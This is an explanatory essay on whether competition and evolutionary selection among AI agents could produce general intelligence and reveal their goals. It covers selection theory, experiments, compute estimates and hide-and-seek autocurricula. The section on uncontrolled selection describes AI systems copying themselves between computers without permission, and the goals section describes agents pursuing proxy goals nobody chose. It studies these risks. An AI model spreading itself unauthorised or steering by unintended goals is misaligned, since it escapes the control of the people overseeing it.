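# Evolving general intelligence through competition among AI agents, and what it would reveal about their goals

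## Evolution, selection and goals in AI systems: the basic ideas

Human intelligence is a product of biological evolution. Organisms competed for food, mates and safety, and those that did better left more descendants. After a very long time, some of those descendants could do mathematics. Some researchers think human-level artificial intelligence (AI) could arise in a similar way if people let artificial agents compete, kept the successful ones and repeated this for long enough. An agent here is any program that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions.

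Evolution also gave humans things they care about, and agents from a similar process might develop goals that nobody chose for them. If researchers could watch such goals form in weak early agents, they might learn something about much more capable agents before anyone built them, but they also might not.

### Variation, heredity and selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour (variation). Offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Variants survive and reproduce at different rates, which counts as selection when their traits cause the difference. An individual's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) thought Lewontin's version was perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its type.

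The three principles do not mention genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to ideas, web browsers and AI systems. It also points out that heredity does not need exact copying. An AI model trained from scratch still resembles earlier models if its builders reuse the old design and data.

Natural selection requires that a trait cause the difference in reproduction, a condition that is easy to overlook. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, saying that variants reproduce at different rates leaves open whether the trait caused the difference. If a flood drowns most of the brown rabbits in a valley because they happened to live by the river, the next generation will be paler, but not because pale fur helped rabbits survive. Biologists call this kind of change drift.

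### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search turns these principles into a procedure: vary a population of candidates, score them, keep the better ones, repeat. Suppose there are six agents, and each takes a turn alone in a small grid world dotted with food. Each agent is a small neural network, in effect a long list of numbers (its weights) that turns what the agent senses into a move. The weights start out random. The search program gives every agent 100 moves and counts the food it collects. It then takes the three best agents, makes two copies of each, adds a small random change to every weight in the copies, and discards the old generation. With invented scores, one generation might go like this:

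| Agent | Food collected | Copies left | Food collected by the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 13 and 10 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 11 and 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 8 and 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | none |
| E | 3 | 0 | none |
| F | 1 | 0 | none |

The average has risen from 6 to 9. The Price equation, a standard formula for evolutionary change, splits that gain into two parts. Selection contributes +3.33, because the three agents that left copies averaged 9.33. Imperfect copying contributes −0.33, because the random changes lowered scores slightly more than they raised them. This loss hardly matters, since the next round will discard the two copies that scored 6, while the copy that scored 13 is a new best and will leave copies of its own. The average rose because the make-up of the population changed, not because any agent learned during its life.

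Computer scientists often use "fitness" to mean the food score, while biologists use it to mean the number of copies. Here the score determines the number of copies, so the word can cover both. The improvement stops if any one of the three principles is removed. If the six agents were identical, the program would have no differences to select on. If the copies had fresh random weights, the average score would return to about 6. If survivors were chosen at random, the population would change only by drift.

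The agents in this example do not compete directly. They would be under competitive selection if all six shared one world with limited food, because each one's score would then depend on how quick the others were. A forager that collects 12 items among slow rivals might collect 5 among fast ones.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on current AI systems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. The population's 20 agents all used the same large language model (a network trained on text to produce text, as in chatbots) and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. Each round, every agent faced the same five-digit arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. Under one market rule, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Under the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token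 of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. Bankrupt agents left the population, and the experimenters replaced each one by having the model reword the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% under the rule that penalized mistakes and fallen from 37% to 10% under the rule that penalized length. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned what the rule was.

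The experimenters also ran a version without selection, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewording alone may have tended to make prompts more careful. Some of the climb to 94% with selection may therefore have come from rewording.

### Four arrangements that share a name

People use "evolution" and "competition" to describe at least four different arrangements among AI systems, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

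In the grid world above, a person decides what counts as success, a program scores and selects agents by that standard, and the offspring inherit weights. In the market experiment, they inherit a prompt. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar setup without a score. Its agents need water, energy and organic matter to survive. An agent that has gathered enough can take a "reproduce" action, which places a copy of it, with random noise added to the weights, in the square behind it. The largest runs held more than 60,000 agents. Some populations evolved long foraging trips inland and back to the water, and some evolved a form of predation. The simulated world determines which agents survive, although the researchers wrote that world's rules and can switch it off.

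Gradient training of agents against each other works differently and can start from a single network. Software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect a measured score, then adjusts all the weights together in the direction that most improves it. When the score is winning a game, the opponent can be a copy or an earlier version of the same network, which is known as self-play. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the task keeps getting harder (an autocurriculum). The software uses the score to select among possible adjustments to one network, without any reproduction or death, and the network keeps nearly everything from one step to the next. Whether to call this "selection" is partly a matter of taste. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues, uses the word broadly and treats gradient descent, the standard form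 of such training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

A language model can also propose the changes in a search over programs. The best-known system of this type is AlphaEvolve, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a numerical score. AlphaEvolve gives some of the higher-scoring programs to a language model, which writes altered versions, and the best of those become the next parents. Usually, each program is itself a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

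The user's evaluator selects among programs, and each new program inherits text from its parent while the language model stays the same. The changes are far from blind, because the model can read the parent program and work out what might improve it. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model agent also designs and runs experiments on a program between evaluations. Biological mutation has no counterpart to this. The candidates are things like methods for packing shapes, so the results are good evidence about search but hardly any evidence about goals.

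The remaining arrangement is uncontrolled selection among AI systems already out in the world. Hendrycks expects companies and militaries to adopt and imitate whichever systems serve them best. Traits that help a system spread would then become common, even if nobody wanted them and the system did not intend to spread. In the extreme case, systems copy themselves from computer to computer without permission. Customers, imitators, the supply of hardware and failed attempts to remove systems would all affect which systems spread, with no single party in control. A new system could inherit weights, code, prompts or just a design idea.

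This is still mostly a forecast. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that humans currently decide which systems to deploy, fund and replicate. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the computer scientist Steels call selection under human control a "breeder" scenario and selection in an open environment an "ecosystem" scenario. They think AI could soon move from the first to the second, but they grant in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry is less alarmed about the timing. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

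### Behaviour and goals

Behaviour is what an agent does in a particular setting, while a goal (or value) is what its choices consistently steer towards across settings. Selection acts on behaviour, and the difference between an agent's behaviour and its goals can go unnoticed for a long time.

If food in the grid world grows only on green squares, an agent that steers towards food takes the same routes as one that steers towards green squares and eats whatever it finds there. Each collects 12 items and leaves two copies of itself. A score that counts food is the same for both, so selection on that score cannot favour either one, however many generations the search runs. The second agent has a proxy goal, which is a goal that accompanied success during selection but was not what was selected for.

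Distribution shift is a change from the situations an agent met in training or selection to different ones. If both agents move to a world where food grows on grey rock, their routes begin to differ, although neither has changed.

Something like this has happened in real training. The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. With the coin somewhere else, the agent still used its skills to get past the obstacles, but it went to the wrong place instead of collecting the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this failure from one in which an agent becomes incompetent in a new setting. The distinction matters for studying evolved agents because an incompetent agent's behavior gives little clue to its goals.

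An observer may be unable to identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone because, as *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out, several goals may fit the same behaviour in a given setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) offers the more hopeful result that a competent agent's past choices narrow down what it will do in a new environment, though not to a single possibility. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that any behavioural measure of goals depends on assumptions built into the definitions of "goal" and "agent". It seems fair to treat any statement about an evolved agent's goals as a hypothesis, to be tested by changing the setting.

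### Two independent questions

The proposal to evolve general intelligence raises two questions. The first is whether competition among artificial agents is a realistic path to human-level AI. The second is whether the goals seen in such agents indicate anything about the goals of later, much more capable versions, however people produce them.

Even if competition among agents can produce general intelligence, that would not settle what goals the resulting agents would have. Suppose that a vast simulated world eventually yields agents as capable as humans, and that their distant ancestors steered towards green squares. Selection may since have replaced that goal many times, or the developers may have retrained the finished agents by gradient methods on a new score. In either case, studying the ancestors would not have helped anyone predict the descendants' goals.

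Even if evolved agents never got beyond the abilities of an insect, they could still help researchers study how selection shapes goals. Researchers could run the same selection hundreds of times, vary the surroundings, and count how often the survivors pursue food and how often they pursue something that merely accompanied food. A consistent pattern in those counts would be a fact about selection, and it might also hold for stronger systems produced in a different way. Some current work is already of this kind. Aaron Walsman, who led the study with the 60,000 agents, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that the aim is to find out what an environment and its agents need for certain behaviours to emerge, not to provide a new way of engineering AI in the near term.

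The question about goals could still matter even if developers built every capable system by gradient training and never evolved one on purpose. Those systems could come under uncontrolled selection once they were at large and competing.

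## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of building intelligence

Humans are the only known case in which selection has produced a general intelligence, so arguments for evolving AI usually start with them. Evolution works by blind variation, whereas engineers understand a good deal about what they make and can plan ahead. If engineers can do at least as well as a blind process, they should be able to build something as intelligent as a human. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both made versions of this argument. Moravec compared AI to the early days of aviation, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

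### Rerunning evolution and outdoing it

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two claims that this reasoning tends to run together. One is that engineers could rerun evolution, by carrying out an evolutionary search on computers that are fast enough. The other is that engineers could outdo evolution, by finding some quicker method of their own. Both claims rest on the same two premises:

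1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes.

A successful rerun of evolution also requires computers that will soon be powerful enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection in our past that mattered for intelligence. The claim that engineers can outdo evolution doesn't require such computers. It assumes instead that whatever is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers either, and that they will probably solve such a problem before too long.

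In the slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists supersonic flight and nuclear fission among the things that people found easier than evolution did. Evolution tries small changes to existing organisms, with huge populations and many generations. People have much less time and fewer resources, but they have theory and foresight. Shulman therefore treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard a problem can be for humans, while granting that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem. It does vary, since bacteria assemble copies of themselves from simple chemicals and nobody has built a machine that can. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that confidence in engineers has to come from somewhere other than the evolutionary argument, so someone who has enough of it does not need evolution as evidence.

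A project that lets artificial agents compete depends on the claim about rerunning evolution, or on something close to it. If developers reached human-level AI by gradient training on human writing, they would have outdone evolution without showing whether competition among agents could also produce human-level AI.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Evolution's success on one planet in a few billion years supports Premise 2 less than it seems to. It suggests that the task cannot have been all that hard, but nobody would have been around to notice if evolution had failed.

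Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with an intelligent species. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces an intelligent species. Either way, every species that wonders about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only where observers exist.

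The presence of bat sonar on Earth is some evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, as Shulman explains. If it were, people would probably live on a planet without it. Human intelligence does not support the same inference, because no human could have lived on a planet without it.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two leading approaches give very different answers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that each observer should reason as if randomly drawn from a reference class of observers, such as "evolved intelligent beings". The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

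An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 planets have life. In the easy world, 100 of them produce an intelligent species. In the hard world, only one does. Each intelligent species has the same number of members, and before taking their own existence into account, those members consider the two worlds equally likely. In the easy world, clever animals outside the intelligent species' own line of ancestry appear on 80% of the planets with such a species. In the hard world, they have a 20% chance of appearing on the one planet that has one.

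| What the observer takes into account | Easy world | Hard world | Probability of the easy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA: intelligence evolved here | true for 100% of observers | true for 100% of observers | 50% |
| SIA: intelligence evolved here | 100 species | 1 species | 99% |
| SSA: clever animals evolved here too | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| SIA: clever animals evolved here too | 80 species | 0.2 species on average | 99.8% |

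Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't change the odds that it evolves easily, because all observers would find that it had evolved on their planet either way. Only the evidence from other animals, such as octopuses, changes those odds. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is almost enough to settle that intelligence evolves easily, even without the evidence from other animals.

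With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, almost no other evidence could outweigh SIA's case against hard intelligence. Even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than easy intelligence, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not hard. But SIA may favour a middling difficulty over extreme ease, because if intelligence arose very quickly everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours with no sign of aliens.

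This would rescue premise 2, but SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Many people will think that an assumption with that consequence should not settle a question about biology. If they reject SIA, they have to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

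The selection effect guarantees that every innovation necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened twice or in another branch of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently arrive at similar traits, is therefore useful evidence even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use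 tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror self-recognition test. Shulman and Bostrom conclude from such cases that complex learning and tool use were probably not extremely hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed.

The evidence has some gaps. A crow's brain may work in a way that does not scale up to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but be useless for everything else. The common ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that all its intelligent descendants inherited. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but every lineage with eyes uses proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they could in principle have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

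There is also no second example of human-level intelligence, so there could be a very hard step between crows and people. But this is weaker evidence for such a step than it seems, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool user. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, borrow the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for this effect, and note that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. They also point out that nearly every ability that seems necessary for human technology, including abstraction and passing on learned behaviour, exists in some form in other animals.

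If human intelligence evolved partly through luck, the implications for AI depend on where that luck occurred. A programmer should not have to worry about luck in the planet's geology. Luck in the design of early neurons might be a problem, although computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons fairly well. The most worrying case would be luck in the last stretch from clever animal to human, because an evolutionary search could then reach the intelligence of a crow and get stuck.

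### What the timing of evolution adds

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become too hot for life in a little over a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests intelligence is rare.

He reasoned that the time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. It would be a coincidence if the two were about the same length, so the typical time is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet, but we don't. It is therefore probably much longer, which means that most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

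Carter's model divides evolution into easy steps, which happen quickly, and hard steps. A step is hard if, once everything it depends on is in place, it would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. If each of *n* hard steps has a small, constant chance of happening per million years, and they must happen in order, the probability that all of them have happened by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete all the steps within their habitable period *T*, the fraction that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the average finishing time as *n*/(*n* + 1) of the period. With one hard step, the average finish is halfway through the period. With four, it is 80% of the way through, which is about when humans appeared.

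These formulas don't depend on how likely each individual step is. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson that explains why. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. Some of the locks would normally take 1, 10 or 100 hours. In the successful attempts, those locks all take about the same time, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years, because any attempt that got stuck on one of them failed and we never heard of it.

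Timing is therefore evidence against a long chain of hard steps, but it doesn't limit how improbable any one step was. With seven hard steps and about 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. The figure falls to about 1.3% with 20 steps and to less than one in a billion with 100. Shulman and Bostrom also infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

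Two papers from 2025 revise this picture in different ways. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) keeps the hard steps but adds delays. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and complex cells took more than a billion years to diversify and help create the conditions for large animals. Watson estimates that these delays total about 1.5 billion years. If no further hard step could happen during them, the best-fitting number of hard steps falls from four to between two and three. One of these is the set of traits that separates humans from their close animal relatives. Watson counts it as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

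Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them. Events that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first lineage may have kept later ones from getting established. For example, about 100 million years ago the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired from a captured bacterium something very similar to chloroplasts, the permanent organs of photosynthesis in plant cells. Biologists had long thought that complex cells had acquired such an organ only once, from a different bacterium more than a billion years ago. Mills and colleagues present their account as a competing alternative to Carter's model, without claiming to have refuted it.

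If they are right, premise 2 is fairly safe, and most of the long wait for humans was due to chemistry that a simulation could skip. Watson's version is less encouraging for evolving AI than its few steps suggest, because the third of his three candidates is the step that a developer would need an evolutionary search to take. The other two, photosynthesis and complex cells, have little to do with the design of minds. Shulman and Bostrom judged overall that SIA strongly supports premise 2, while SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. The 2025 work does not seem to change that judgement much.

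### The computing cost of a rerun

Even if premise 2 is true, rerunning evolution would still require enough computing power. Most of the computation in an evolutionary search usually goes into testing candidates, and testing a brain means running it, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons a rerun would have to simulate. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Humans barely affect the total, since there were fewer than ten million of them before agriculture.

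The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model uses about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and an electrically realistic one uses 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons as single units could need a thousand times less than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Their inputs give the upper figure, but the lower one should be nearer 10³⁴, because running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10³⁴ operations per second even if each neuron needs only one operation per simulated second. The best supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

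Ajeya Cotra made a different count in her 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The report used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate the computation needed to train such a system. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the numbers behind the evolution anchor:

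- about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared (a billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶, but a factor of three hardly matters here)
- about 10²¹ animals alive at any given time
- about 10⁴ operations per second for each animal, roughly the level of a nematode worm

Multiplied together, these come to 10⁴¹ operations in total. Shulman and Bostrom instead gave a rate that a computer would have to keep up for a year. With their simple neuron model, that would add up to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, some 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A well-studied nematode species has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's count implies about thirty times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom's, and about thirty times fewer operations per neuron. The remaining factor of three comes from rounding the years.

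### How far away is 10⁴¹?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, it would reach the anchor about 20 years after Grok 4 (log(2 × 10¹⁴)/log(5) ≈ 20). Newer models may have used more, but a run five times as large would make that date only one year earlier.

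Nobody knows whether such growth can last, so the twenty-year figure is not a forecast. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* breaks the growth down into higher spending, cheaper computation and longer training runs, and puts the combined rate at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the wait would be about 26 years. But spending cannot outgrow the world economy, and training runs cannot keep getting longer forever. If all the growth came from better hardware, at the pace that Shulman and Bostrom cited in 2012 (a factor of ten every 6.7 years), the wait would be about 96 years.

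Better algorithms could shorten the wait. The same essay estimates that they make each operation about three times as effective every year, which raises the total growth to 10.7 times a year and reduces the wait to 14 years. However, those gains come from training today's neural networks and may not carry over to a search that also has to discover the network design and the learning method.

### Is the anchor really an upper bound?

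Cotra used the evolution anchor as a high estimate and gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe the reasoning, human designs and training methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, so developers should not need more computation than evolution did. They call the anchor a soft upper bound. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contrasts it with Cotra's lifetime anchor, which counts only the computation in one human lifetime and assumes that intelligence comes mostly from learning. The evolution anchor assumes that most of the work is in finding the brain's initial structure and its way of learning.

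The bound holds only if premise 2 is true. If evolution produces intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million, developers would have to faithfully rerun a planet's history about a million times to expect one success. That would increase the computation required by six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which matches the largest anthropic correction that Ahuja and Schmidt report, from the researcher Ege Erdil. If the odds were one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer would be enough.

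Cotra's count also leaves out the animals' environment. A brain cannot learn to find food unless the food is simulated too, and the computation this takes depends heavily on the level of detail. Using as much computation for the environment as for the brains would only double the total. That would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10,000 per second for each of 10²¹ worms, to simulate everything it touches and eats.

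Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of the missing compute. The table adds how many years it would take to reach each estimate from Grok 4's training compute, if compute grew fivefold each year.

| Version of the evolution anchor | Operations | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's alternative, based on solar energy and the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
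| Cotra's original figure | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Erdil's figure, based on solar energy and the physical limit of efficient computing | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Cotra's figure with the largest anthropic correction | 10⁴⁷ | 29 |
| Simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

The last column makes the differences look smaller than they are. Each extra factor of ten adds only about 1.4 years if computation keeps growing fivefold a year, but 48 years of that growth would multiply today's computation by more than 10³³. The molecular simulation is best read as a sign of how little anyone knows about the detail required. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours because the answer would have depended on speculation about what might work rather than on what evolution had done.

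The evolution anchor also matters little for predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's central forecast, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was closer to 200%. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and removing them barely changes the forecast. Progress since 2020 has come from systems trained with a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations. This supports the claim that engineers can outdo evolution, though these systems learned from text written by people, who are products of evolution. It is not much evidence about how much computation it would take to rerun evolution from scratch.

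A rerun might also take far less computation than any figure in the table, because natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of the remaining selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Someone running the search on purpose could avoid a lot of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom were unsure whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

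The case for a rerun depends more on the size of this saving than on any other number. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure down to 10³⁶, which is still about 13 years away at fivefold growth per year. A saving of 10 would cut the wait to about six years, and with 15, a rerun would take less computing power than training Grok 4 did. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough, but they assumed that computing power would grow much more slowly than it has.

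One saving they suggested was to give the evolving agents "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests". Designing such a progression by hand would take a lot of work, but competing agents might provide it for one another, as in the autocurriculum of self-play.

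## Competition between agents as a source of general skills

Competing agents can replace hand-written tests only if the tasks they set each other are hard enough to separate good candidates from bad ones, but not so hard that every candidate fails.

### How rivals set each other's tasks

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with the board game Go. Suppose a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block this solution and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The difficulty then depends on the opponent, who can keep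 improving.

Hide-and-seek illustrates how competition between agents can produce one skill after another. Each figure is invented and gives the share of games in which the hider stays hidden.

| Hider's skill | Seeker wanders at random | Seeker chases | Seeker chases and climbs ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs away | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Builds a shelter | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Builds a shelter and removes the ramps | 90% | 90% | 90% |

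1. At first, the seekers wander at random. All three kinds of hider do equally well, so selection cannot favour building shelters.
2. Some seekers start to chase. They catch more of the hiders that run away, so chasing spreads among the seekers.
3. The hiders now have a new task. Those that build shelters stay hidden in 90% of games instead of 40%, so building spreads.
4. Chasing alone no longer earns the seekers much. Those that also climb ramps catch 60% of the builders instead of 10%, so climbing spreads.
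5. Removing the ramps was pointless until then, but it now raises a hider's success from 40% to 90%.

This sequence of skills is an autocurriculum. Nobody planned its order, and each skill became useful only once the other side had learned the one before it. Leibo and colleagues call the process "exploration by exploitation". Designers of learning agents usually have to make them try unfamiliar actions, even though this lowers their current score. Here, each agent can do whatever works best at the moment, and it ends up in new situations because its old behaviour stops working.

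Cooperation can have a similar effect. A community that shares a fishery may need rules against overfishing, then people to enforce the rules, and then some way to check on the enforcers.

### From competition to general intelligence

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that definition, the diversity and complexity of an agent's environments limit how intelligent it can become, so researchers who want more intelligent agents have to keep building new environments. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose that life on Earth avoided it because every species is part of other species' environments. For example, early photosynthesizers released the oxygen that many later organisms depended on.

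In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo applied this idea to how people might build general intelligence. Machine learning would need a sequence of tasks that develops general thinking skills, which could be very difficult to design. For games such as Go, self-play had already generated the training tasks automatically. The same approach might work for general skills with many agents in a large simulated world, and Ngo thought human evolution was a very good reason to take that possibility seriously. Once the agents had general skills, they would need little further training to do useful jobs, much as people learn modern professions in a few years although their ancestors were never selected for doing them.

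Ngo's evidence that the sequence would be hard to design is weaker now. He pointed out that the systems of 2020 did very well at Go, StarCraft and language modelling without seeming to have very general skills. Language models have since become far more general, mostly by learning from human writing. Competition in a simulated world may still be one way to produce general intelligence, but it no longer looks like the only way to get a good curriculum.

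Ngo also predicted that such agents would show their most intelligent behaviour in skills they weren't directly rewarded for. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions to get more food than their rivals. Researchers would care much more about those skills than about the food, but food is easier to count, so they would choose rewards that matter little in themselves and rely on competition to produce the skills. Ngo worried about the motives that agents might develop in the process and suggested rewarding them for obeying human instructions, but most experiments so far have been about skills.

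### Skills that nobody rewarded

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) ran a much richer version of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated space with walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders scored +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earned no points for using a box or a ramp.

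The agents learned by gradient training and self-play. At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get in over the top. Within about 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

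The researchers had expected the contest to end at that point, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they started building. The agents learned to use tools although the reward depended only on who could see whom, a pattern Ngo described a year later.

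Baker and colleagues compared competition with a method that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents trained with that method moved the boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when everything in the scene counted, presumably because there were easier ways to produce something new. Agents trained through competition learned to move the boxes without a person specifying that boxes mattered.

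The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. The researchers tested the hide-and-seek agents on five tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had learned by seeking novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, which involved remembering a starting position, working out the order in which to lock boxes, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the novelty seekers at keeping track of how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall.

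The remaining test was to build a shelter around an object. The agents had already played hundreds of millions of games in which the hiders built shelters, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, and reached the same final score. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused. They think the three successes came from useful ways of perceiving the scene, which transfer more easily than skills.

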